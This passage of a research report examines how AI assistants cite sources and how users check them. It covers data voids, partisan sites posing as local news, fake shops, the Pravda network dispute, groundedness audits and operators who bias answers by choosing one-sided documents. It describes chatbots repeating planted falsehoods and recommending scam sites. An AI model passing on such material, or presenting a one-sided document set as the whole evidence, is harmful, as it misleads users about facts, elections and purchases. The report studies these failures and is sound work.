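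In every row of the last table, users did worse than they would have by accepting every answer from the 90% assistant. This is partly because of the misleading questions, but a similar gap has appeared in medicine. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. The AI models, which are now old, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using them identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Making users more suspicious of everything is therefore a poor goal, since they also do worse when they reject or misunderstand good answers.

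### Verification buttons

Making the option to check an answer more noticeable can get more people to use it. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who thought they were trying a new AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question and got false information back, in a more or less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

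Participants also saw one of four versions of the screen. The first had no way to verify the answer, and the second had a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The third had a button for checking whether evidence backed the answer, which participants had to press before continuing. In the fourth, pressing the button was optional.

In a study described in a Penn State news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), participants found the more conversational assistant more credible, even though its claims were false. A warning icon was not enough to counter this. Credibility fell only among people who pressed a button, which nearly half of those who had the choice did.

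That is a high rate compared with the other studies:

| Study | Setting | How often people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Ordinary Google searches with an AI Overview | Clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Students judging ChatGPT's answers | Click rate of about 12% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Online experiment | Opened a link for 25.8% of answers that had them |
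| Liao and Sundar | One question to a health assistant | Nearly half used the optional button |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Thinking aloud on a video call | Checked sources in 63.8% of cases that had them |

The measures aren't equivalent, but checking was most common where the setting drew attention to accuracy. Someone with only one answer to consider, or with a researcher watching, is in a different situation from someone making their twentieth search of the day, so we can't assume that half of all users would keep pressing a verification button once it was no longer new.

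The experiment also does not show whether the button improves judgement, because every answer was false. Anything that made people more suspicious would have looked like a success. A fair test would include true answers and measure whether people still believed them after checking.

### Advisers backed by an organisation

Users may be less inclined to check a chatbot that speaks for an airline, a hospital or their employer, because they can reasonably assume the organisation stands behind its answers. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on these chatbots and found few direct studies in real settings, so most of the findings they report come from experiments with general chatbots and search tools.

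Scepticism means realising that an answer may need checking, verification means checking it, and reliance means letting it affect a decision. Attempted verification is also different from successful verification. A patient might be sceptical of a hospital chatbot's incorrect advice about a drug and try to verify it in the cited leaflet, but misread the dosage table and rely on the advice anyway.

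Nearly all of the 18 studies in the main table measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. If a warning label fails to change people's decisions, they may have ignored the label, not bothered to check, or checked and missed the error. Each problem would need a different remedy, but researchers can't tell them apart by measuring only reliance.

General warnings have not been very effective. In one randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Specific information seems more promising. In another study, telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them spot its errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation may undermine its own warning by advertising the system as reliable.

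A warning may not protect an organisation from liability for its chatbot's errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, despite the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The customer could have found the correct information elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal did not treat that as an excuse.

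### What stops people from checking

Checking takes time and usually finds nothing wrong. In the Theta experiment, people spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. If opening the source caused all of this difference and the difference in accuracy, checking 100 answers from an assistant that is right 90% of the time would take an extra 103 minutes. The user would avoid about one more of the ten errors and accept about six more of the right answers. That may be worthwhile for a medical dose, but few people would do it to settle a trivia question. Not checking is often sensible, but users must decide whether to check before they know which answers are wrong.

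Users can tell little about whether an answer is correct from how it reads. When Theta's answers had explanations but no sources, participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for correct answers and 5.51 for incorrect ones. Explanations may also discourage checking. People opened sources slightly less often when the answer included an explanation, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

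Users often miss even an obvious contradiction. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for incorrect answers contradicted themselves. For example, the answer about Brazil said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the other incorrect answers with explanations.

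In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants used a friendly chatbot that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". They were more likely than the other participants to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers, although the tone did not significantly affect how often they checked or how accurate they were. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust it.

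People may also lack the knowledge to judge what they find. One question in that experiment asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The answer is Colombia, but the chatbot sometimes answered Venezuela, and someone who checked that on Wikipedia would have found a table supporting it. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web pages conflict, which helps explain why visiting more pages did not make participants more accurate.

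Searching can even strengthen a false belief. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news stories, published by Aslett and colleagues in 2024. Searching online to evaluate a false or misleading story made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate it as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable pages.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who were more familiar with AI terms and tools did not check more often, but they were more likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers think these people were better at evaluating the answer and the pages they found.

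## False and partisan documents from the open web

An answer can match its source and still be wrong, as with the hoax about the Euro 2024 final. Even if the assistant invents nothing and reads the page correctly, it can still repeat a false claim from the page it finds.

### How a false page becomes a cited answer

Less than two weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

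A page like this reaches the user in five steps:

1. Someone publishes it. The Beacon describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan.
2. A user asks a question that few other pages answer. Newspapers probably publish little that compares the candidates for one House seat on one issue.
3. The search returns the page because it closely matches the question.
4. The model summarises the page, usually without challenging it, since models tend to follow the documents they get.
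5. The software attaches a link, and the user sees what looks like the name of a local newspaper.

A data void is a shortage of good pages on a topic. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd used the term for search engines in a 2019 report. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) apply it to chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, saying that when reliable sources don't cover a topic, the model works from whatever else the search finds.

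A data void can appear suddenly. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its official website disappeared after the retailer Next absorbed the business. Shoppers were likely to keep searching for the brand, and scammers put up copies of the site. ChatGPT recommended the fraudulent sites when asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags, according to Futurism.

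A groundedness check would miss most of these cases. The claim that McCann has the "most" detailed affordability plan might fail, since a site about one candidate can't show that his plan is more detailed than his opponents'. But "According to the Kalamazoo Beacon, McCann has a detailed affordability plan" would be fully grounded and would presumably pass, even though it comes from what amounts to a campaign advertisement.

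Adding web search may therefore make some answers worse. TIME reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots became more likely to repeat false claims about the news during the year they gained web search. The models and the claims also changed in that time, so search may not be the whole cause. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes research in which built-in web search was not enough to make models good fact-checkers, but high-quality evidence chosen for them improved their results.

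### An audit of credibility and groundedness

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured how much of an answer rests on credible pages. They took 100 claims that fact-checking organisations had checked, 20 on each of five topics. One was that weather radars had pushed clouds towards Valencia and caused the storms of October 2024. The researchers reworded the claims to make a search less likely to lead straight to the original fact check.

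They put each claim to four assistants in six wordings, which made about 600 conversations per assistant. The assistants were ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, ChatGPT on GPT-5, Perplexity, and Qwen Chat from the Chinese company Alibaba. Software typed the questions into the assistants' ordinary websites with web search switched on, so the answers should resemble what users saw in the second half of 2025.

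The scoring worked as follows:

1. The researchers rated each cited site, mainly with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 sites. "Mostly factual" or better counted as credible, while "low", "very low" and satire counted as non-credible. Social media fell in between.
2. A language model split each answer into short factual statements. It set aside opinions, questions and statements that only reported what other people were claiming.
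3. For each statement, software found the five most relevant extracts from the pages the assistant had cited.
4. The language model judged whether the extracts supported the statement. It made separate judgements for credible and non-credible pages.

With *V* as the set of statements to check, this gives three scores:

groundedness = (statements in *V* that any cited page supports) / |*V*|

credible groundedness = (statements in *V* that a credible page supports) / |*V*|

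non-credible groundedness = (statements in *V* that a non-credible page supports) / |*V*|

Suppose an answer makes ten statements. A newspaper supports five of them, a hoax site supports four, and nothing supports the last. The answer's groundedness is 90%, but its credible groundedness is only 50%.

These are the overall results:

| Assistant | Cited sources that are credible | Cited sources that are non-credible | Groundedness | Credible groundedness | Non-credible groundedness |
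|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1.4% |

GPT-5 ranks second on groundedness but third on credible groundedness, and it has the lowest share of credible sources. Its two groundedness scores differ by nine percentage points. Most of that gap comes from pages with a middling rating or none, because pages rated non-credible supported very few of its statements.

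Small gaps between these scores are unreliable. On health, Qwen Chat's credible groundedness (80.8%) was higher than its overall groundedness (77.3%), which would be impossible if both scores came from the same judgements on the same statements. The test is also lenient, because when a passage had no citation, the researchers accepted support from any page cited in the conversation.

The low percentages for non-credible sources partly reflect how many pages the assistants cite. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site, compared with 14% for GPT-4o, 4% for Qwen Chat and 3.5% for Perplexity, which cited only about six sources at a time. A single bad source can also support much of an answer. When Qwen Chat cited a non-credible site, such sites supported around 60% of the factual statements in its answer.

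The share of non-credible sources varied by topic:

| Topic | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| US politics | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Local issues | 1.3% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Climate change | 3.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Russia-Ukraine war | 4.6% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

The war and climate change had the most non-credible citations, probably because campaigners publish so much about both. The problem was different for local issues, which included claims that Malta has one of the world's highest asthma rates and that 82% of Bulgarian pupils up to the eighth grade use drugs. GPT-5's groundedness was slightly lower on local issues than on health (82.7% against 86.3%), but its credible groundedness was much lower (63.9% against 82.3%). A user would have seen answers that matched their sources almost as well, but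 the sources were weaker.

This is what one would expect from data voids, though the rating system may explain part of it. Small outlets in Malta or Bulgaria are less likely to have a rating, and a statement that only unrated pages support can't count towards credible groundedness, however good those pages are.

The wording of the question had a small effect. In half of the conversations, the researchers played a fact-checker with prompts such as "Is it true that…?" In the other half, they played someone who already believed the claim and wanted more details. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer. GPT-5's rose from 1.9% to 2.2%, while its share of credible sources fell from 72.8% to 69.9%. The shares of non-credible sources for Perplexity and Qwen Chat hardly changed. The margins of error on that measure overlap for all four assistants,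 so the effect is uncertain. One of the three fact-checker prompts began "Given that", followed by the claim, so it assumed the claim was true, which could have hidden part of the difference between sceptical and credulous users.

GPT-5 switched to a slower reasoning mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of the sources were credible and 0.4% non-credible, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% in the rest. Reasoning may have led to better sources, but the switch was automatic, so the claims that triggered it may instead have had better sources available.

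The audit did not score whether the assistants reached the right verdict on each claim, and an assistant can cite mostly reputable sites and still accept a false claim. This may be why Perplexity looks so much better here than in a NewsGuard audit from August 2025, where it gave false claims in 47% of its answers, more than ChatGPT (40%), Gemini (17%) or Claude (10%), according to Euronews (2025). The two audits also used different claims and prompts.

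Seeing the source would have warned users in some of these conversations. GPT-5 cited the Russian foreign ministry's site more than any other non-credible site, and most readers would know to be careful with the ministry's account of the war. But GPT-5 also cited Climate Science News, a non-credible site whose name makes it sound reliable.

### Political sites that look like local newspapers

Americans call partisan websites that pose as independent local news "pink slime". Two NewsGuard analysts tested how often chatbots cite them and published the results in Politico magazine in September 2026 as *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. They chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven assistants about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered.

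The assistants cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). The percentages for each assistant work out to 17 of 24 answers for ChatGPT, 13 each for Copilot and Perplexity, 12 for Claude, 10 for Gemini, 9 for Meta AI and 7 for Grok. In 7.7% of all answers, the text cited only these sites, although the list of sources at the end included others.

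The analysts asked only about subjects that the 12 sites had covered, which are the questions most likely to bring up those sites, so these figures don't mean that half of all election answers rely on partisan sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells reliability labels for news sources.

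A separate test, however, gave a similar result. When NPR asked about competitive House races, ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 answers, about half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). The Kalamazoo Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat, all part of a group of 37 identified by the security firm VisionHeight. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so an assistant with access to the same web doesn't have to cite them.

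In NewsGuard's audit, the assistants cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts suggest that the gap arose because the left-leaning sites published far more often. If they are right, a political group can get its sites cited in more answers by publishing more, whether or not the model is biased towards its side.

Most voters would not have known from the source's name that it was partisan. A name like the Kalamazoo Beacon suggests an ordinary newspaper, and only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a site was partisan. A voter who opened the article might not have noticed either. The site's list of stories, all about one candidate, was a much better clue, but people checking a citation don't normally read the publisher's other work. Clicking through the site would not have revealed who was behind it, since NPR's reporters tried to find out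 and couldn't.

Partisan sources are only one problem with chatbots' answers about elections. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on many news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. It found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, so readers can't tell from it how often the sources were at fault.

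### Fake shops and invented reputations

A bad source can also cost the user money. In November 2026, The Verge reported on a test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, whether they shipped abroad and which regional websites they had. Podqi checked 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), looking for sites that impersonated real retailers, posed as ones that had closed, or sold counterfeits.

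Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, about one answer in 20 recommended a risky site. The problem was worst for smaller brands and for questions about regional websites, where there are probably fewer genuine pages.

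Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, advises shoppers to verify a source before entering card details. This is sensible, but the link is less useful as a safeguard here than in a news answer. A reader who opens a dubious article loses a minute, while a shopper who opens a fake shop is already where the fraud happens. Someone who knows the brand's real address might notice that the fake one looks wrong, but a shopper who asks an assistant for the website probably doesn't know it. To be safe, the shopper needs evidence from somewhere else, such as the address on the packaging of an earlier purchase.

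People have also planted false information to see whether assistants would repeat it. According to Landymore, a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, a title he had made up. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the digital marketing agency Fractl found that AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs. The 100% figure was the worst result, not the average.

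A search for an invented person or company is an extreme case of a data void, because no honest page exists to contradict the false one. Showing the source would help a reader who noticed that all the praise came from the person or company being praised. Someone choosing a supplier has good reason to check this, but few people would check a claim about a hot-dog contest, where being wrong also matters less.

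### False images and stories

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about claims and images it was investigating and recorded 39 major errors over five months. Most involved pictures or video. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT all accepted an AI-generated image of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok and ChatGPT said footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Full Fact's figure is a count of errors, so it can't be compared with the percentages from other tests.

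Naming a source would have helped users little in many of these cases, because the model had misinterpreted the image. In at least one answer, though, the chatbot linked to fake news articles as evidence, and a user who opened them would have found that they seemed to confirm the answer.

Full Fact also repeated some questions after publishing its own articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted the Artemis image, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Having a reliable page online was not enough to correct these answers, since the assistant still has to find the page and connect it with the image in the question.

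### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of Kremlin-linked websites that translate and republish pro-Russian material in bulk. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33% of answers to relevant questions. It described the network as "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with false articles so that they enter a model's training data or its search results.

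Alyukov and colleagues tested that explanation on 22 April 2025 and found much lower rates. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

The citations depended heavily on the kind of prompt:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
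|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five closely matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Three about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. The network's sites appeared only in answers about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, such as particular stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. If the network had influenced the models broadly, its sites should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims.

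They also object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, did not publish the full set, and did not separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own count includes only answers that confirmed the claim.

The choice of prompts explains at most part of the difference. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate for those prompts would be 21 out of 160, or 13%, still far below 33%. The rest must come from the way NewsGuard counted, the other prompts it used, the chatbots it tested, or changes to the chatbots between the two tests. Without NewsGuard's full prompts and coding rules, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

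The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests. A network that publishes enormous numbers of articles will fill many data voids without aiming at any of them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could target a void deliberately, but argue that Pravda doesn't seem to, because it republishes material whether or not other media have covered the story. That argument is about the network's intentions, and the user gets the same page either way. Their study is small, and they did not test other explanations directly.

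Vykopal and colleagues' audit supports the view that Pravda citations are uncommon. GPT-4o cited the network's main site only eight times among 8,416 citations, even though a fifth of the claims were about the war and the researchers had looked for claims from Russian disinformation campaigns. But about three-quarters of the roughly 130 disinformation citations on the war led to Russian propaganda outlets, so Pravda is only a small part of the problem.

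Checking for Pravda links would not have exposed most of the false answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. In the other 30 answers with a Pravda link, the chatbot usually warned that the claim was unverified or associated it with disinformation, but about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation. Readers who don't know the network could mistake it for an ordinary news site, particularly since *Pravda* is the name of a famous Russian newspaper.

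A later test suggests that the assistants were rejecting most state propaganda by mid-2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. In July, they asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

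The three tests count different things:

| Test | Prompts | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network, with no full list published | Repeating a claim, including some answers that flagged it, according to critics | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, some on well-known claims and some on obscure ones | Confirming the claim | 5% |
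| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 state-backed stories, each with a neutral and a leading question | Anything less than a clear debunking | About 25% |

The increase from 5% to 25% therefore doesn't show that chatbots got worse. An answer that hedged at first but reached the right conclusion would have counted as a failure in NPR's test but not in the one by Alyukov and colleagues. NewsGuard's own audits, which use false claims spreading in the news at the time, still give higher rates. Eleven chatbots repeated such claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

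NPR also compared the assistants with ordinary search. It counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. Judged by a similarly narrow standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Someone who gives up on chatbots will probably use a search engine, which can return the same false pages without any comment on them.

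Weak sources still seem to have affected the answers. State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

In one of NPR's examples, the named source made a false story more believable. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Lawfare describes this kind of impersonation as increasingly common among state-backed propaganda outlets. A user who judged the answer by its source would have relied on the reputation of a respected magazine. Searching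 *Le Point* for the article might have exposed the fake, but only if the user took its absence as a sign that the story was false. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

ChatGPT handled a similar problem better when NPR asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. It answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Users could learn from this answer where the claim had started and why to doubt it, which they could not have learned from a link to a page repeating the number.

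## Documents selected by the assistant's operator

In the cases above, outsiders published the misleading pages and the assistant found them. The operator decides which documents an assistant may use. It can mislead users by leaving out documents that contradict the ones it includes, even if it publishes nothing false.

### Legitimate and misleading selection

Limiting an assistant to chosen documents is usually a sensible precaution. A hospital or manufacturer that does this keeps its chatbot from taking a drug dose or a repair instruction from a stranger's forum post. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLMind Chat, a medical assistant that answers only from the manual for ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

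One sign of misleading selection is that the operator picks documents for their conclusions rather than their origin. For example, a company that picks studies because they favour its product will leave out any that don't. A hospital that uses guidelines because its specialists approved them is selecting legitimately, and it will keep a guideline even if it advises against a treatment the hospital sells. The distinction isn't perfect, since an operator can choose a publisher for its predictable conclusions.

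Suppose a hospital's assistant answers from the hospital's guidelines, while a company that sells a sleep supplement gives its assistant only the favourable studies. A user could observe the following:

| What the user does | Hospital's assistant | Supplement company's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the citation | A hospital guideline | A published study |
| Opens the source | It supports the answer | It supports the answer |
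| Reads the description of the assistant | "Answers from our guidelines" | "Answers from published research" |
| Asks for evidence against the treatment | Any warnings in the guideline | "I found no studies against it" |
| Searches elsewhere | Other guidelines, which may or may not agree | Studies that found no benefit |

Opening the source gives the same result in both cases. The supplement company's description is true but incomplete. Asking its assistant for opposing evidence could mislead a user further, because the user may take "I found no studies" to mean that none exist. A search elsewhere would reveal the missing studies, but not whether the company left them out deliberately or didn't know about them.

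### Early warnings from developers

Prabhumoye and colleagues showed in 2021 that a few hand-picked false articles could distort an answer. Other developers of grounded dialogue systems gave similar warnings, mostly in short ethics statements at the end of papers about making models follow their documents more closely.

In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) labelled each training reply by whether it avoided the first person, how many of its words came from the source document, and whether the document implied it. To generate new replies, they set all three labels to their best values. They also had the model try up to ten times until a reply passed. With both methods combined, the share of one model's replies that a classifier judged to be implied by the document rose from 45.1% to 94.0%.

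They describe the documents as ones "we implicitly trust" and warn that someone could misuse such a model by giving it evidence from unreliable sources. They advise developers to consider whether their sources are reliable and unbiased, advice that matters more as the method improves.

Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model*, took a different approach. With *x* as the response, *c* as the conversation and *d* as the document, their system looks for the response that maximises

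*p*(*d* | *x*, *c*)<sup>λ₁</sup> × *p*(*x* | *c*)<sup>λ₂</sup>

The first term is high when the response contains enough information to reconstruct the document. The second is high when the response is natural in the conversation, regardless of what the document contains. Raising λ₁ makes the model copy more from the document. Neither term measures whether the document is true, and Daheim and colleagues warn that people could misuse grounded systems by basing them on misinformation or other harmful documents.

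Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, say they assume that the document is trustworthy because they used only pre-selected examples from Wikipedia, and they call for more work on measuring the trustworthiness of sources. They also point out that a system can get the highest score on their automatic measure of groundedness by repeating its document word for word.

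None of these three papers tested the misuse it warned about. Their warnings mainly concern unreliable or harmful documents, but an operator can also mislead people with accurate documents.

### Misleading by omission

Suppose researchers have published ten equally large and careful studies of the sleep supplement. In three of them, people who took it fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average. The other seven found no difference. The company gives its assistant only the three favourable studies, and a user asks whether the supplement works. The assistant answers:

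"Yes. Three studies found that people who took it fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average."

Each of the three citations leads to a real study that supports the sentence, so citation recall and citation precision are both 100%. But the average effect across all ten studies is (3 × 12 + 7 × 0) / 10 = 3.6 minutes, less than a third of the figure in the answer. A user who opens all three links will probably trust the answer more. If the company had picked three of the ten studies at random, it would have had a 1 in 120 chance of getting exactly these three, but the user can't calculate this without knowing about the other seven.

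This answer meets all four conditions for disclosure to work. The documents are credible, the answer's statement about the studies matches the documents, the assistant used the documents it named, and the user may have read and understood them. But the user also needs to know whether the documents fairly represent the available evidence.

In the notation above, the model writes *x* from *p*(*x* | *c*, *d*). The operator uses a rule *S* to choose *d* from the full set of relevant documents *D*, so *d* = *S*(*D*). A citation shows the user *d*, but not *S* or *D*. If the three favourable studies were also the three most recent, the user could not tell from the citations whether the operator's rule was to use favourable studies or recent ones.

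Yang and colleagues measured how far accurate but one-sided documents can shift answers. They used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and added documents that all argued for one side. Two people checked a sample of 252 documents and, after reviewing doubtful cases, judged that all contained verifiable claims and took a clear side. The main test gave Claude Opus 4.8 the five documents that the search ranked highest.

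Another model scored each answer as +1 if it supported the proposal in the question, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. An average of +0.37 therefore means that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 37 percentage points. The first column shows how much of the debate material on each topic the researchers had added, on average:

| Share of added documents | Average score with supporting documents added | Average score with opposing documents added |
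|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot, shifted in the same directions. A standard test of groundedness wouldn't detect these shifts, because an answer can faithfully repeat a one-sided set of documents. The experiment simulated an outsider adding documents to a mixed collection. An operator has more control and could remove one side entirely, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

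They also tested a remedy in which software classified the retrieved documents and picked two in favour, two against and one neutral, and the prompt warned the model that the material might be unbalanced. At the highest share of added documents, the remedy moved the average score from +0.373 to +0.024 when those documents were supporting, and from −0.325 to +0.019 when they were opposing. The warning alone was much less effective, leaving scores of +0.256 and −0.291, because a prompt can't supply missing evidence.

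This remedy works for an operator who wants balanced answers, but it can't help users if the operator doesn't install it or has removed the opposing documents. Citing equal numbers of sources for each side can also misrepresent the evidence. If an assistant cited two studies that favoured the sleep supplement and two that didn't, the research would look evenly divided, even though seven of the ten studies found no benefit.

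### How one-sided assistants affect users

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested how people use search assistants with a built-in opinion. Participants researched universal healthcare, student debt relief or federal funding for sanctuary cities (US cities that limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement), then wrote a short essay.

The first experiment had 115 participants and no deliberate bias. Everyone searched the same balanced set of documents, using a conventional search engine, a GPT-4 assistant without references or the same assistant with references. Each person's score was the percentage of their queries that favoured their existing view minus the percentage that opposed it. The average score was 1.5% with the search engine, 15.0% with the assistant and 16.2% with the assistant that showed references. People therefore searched more one-sidedly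 with an assistant even when its documents were balanced, and references did not prevent this.

In the second experiment, the researchers made some assistants agree with the user's opinion and others disagree. They did this by limiting the documents to one side of the debate plus neutral material, and by writing prompts that told the model to favour that side. The documents came from sources that the researchers considered trustworthy. The results cover 223 people:

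| Measure | Assistant agreed with user | Neutral assistant | Assistant disagreed with user |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far queries favoured the user's view | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| How far essay sentences favoured the user's view | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Shift towards a stronger version of the user's view, in points on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Perceived bias (3 is neutral; higher favours the user) | 3.28 | 3.05 | 2.64 |

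The large increase in one-sided queries with the agreeable assistant was statistically significant, but its effects on essays and attitudes, compared with the neutral assistant, fell just short of significance. The 75 people in the neutral group had also taken part in the first experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign everyone at the same time. The comparison between the agreeable and disagreeable assistants doesn't depend on the neutral group, and it showed significant differences in both queries and essays.

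Users noticed when an assistant was biased against them, but did not rate an assistant that agreed with them as significantly more biased than a neutral one. Users are least likely to look for documents the operator left out when the ones they see support what they already believe.

About half of the users saw references. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the references had very little effect on how people searched or how polarised their opinions became. People clicked on an average of 0.43 references per session. Anyone who clicked while using a biased assistant would have found a genuine article, with no sign that the researchers had removed articles supporting the other side.

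A modest effect of references could have gone unnoticed, because each combination of bias and display had only about 37 people and the main analysis of the biased assistants combined the versions with and without references. The researchers also changed the documents and the prompts together, so the results don't show how much the choice of documents contributed on its own.

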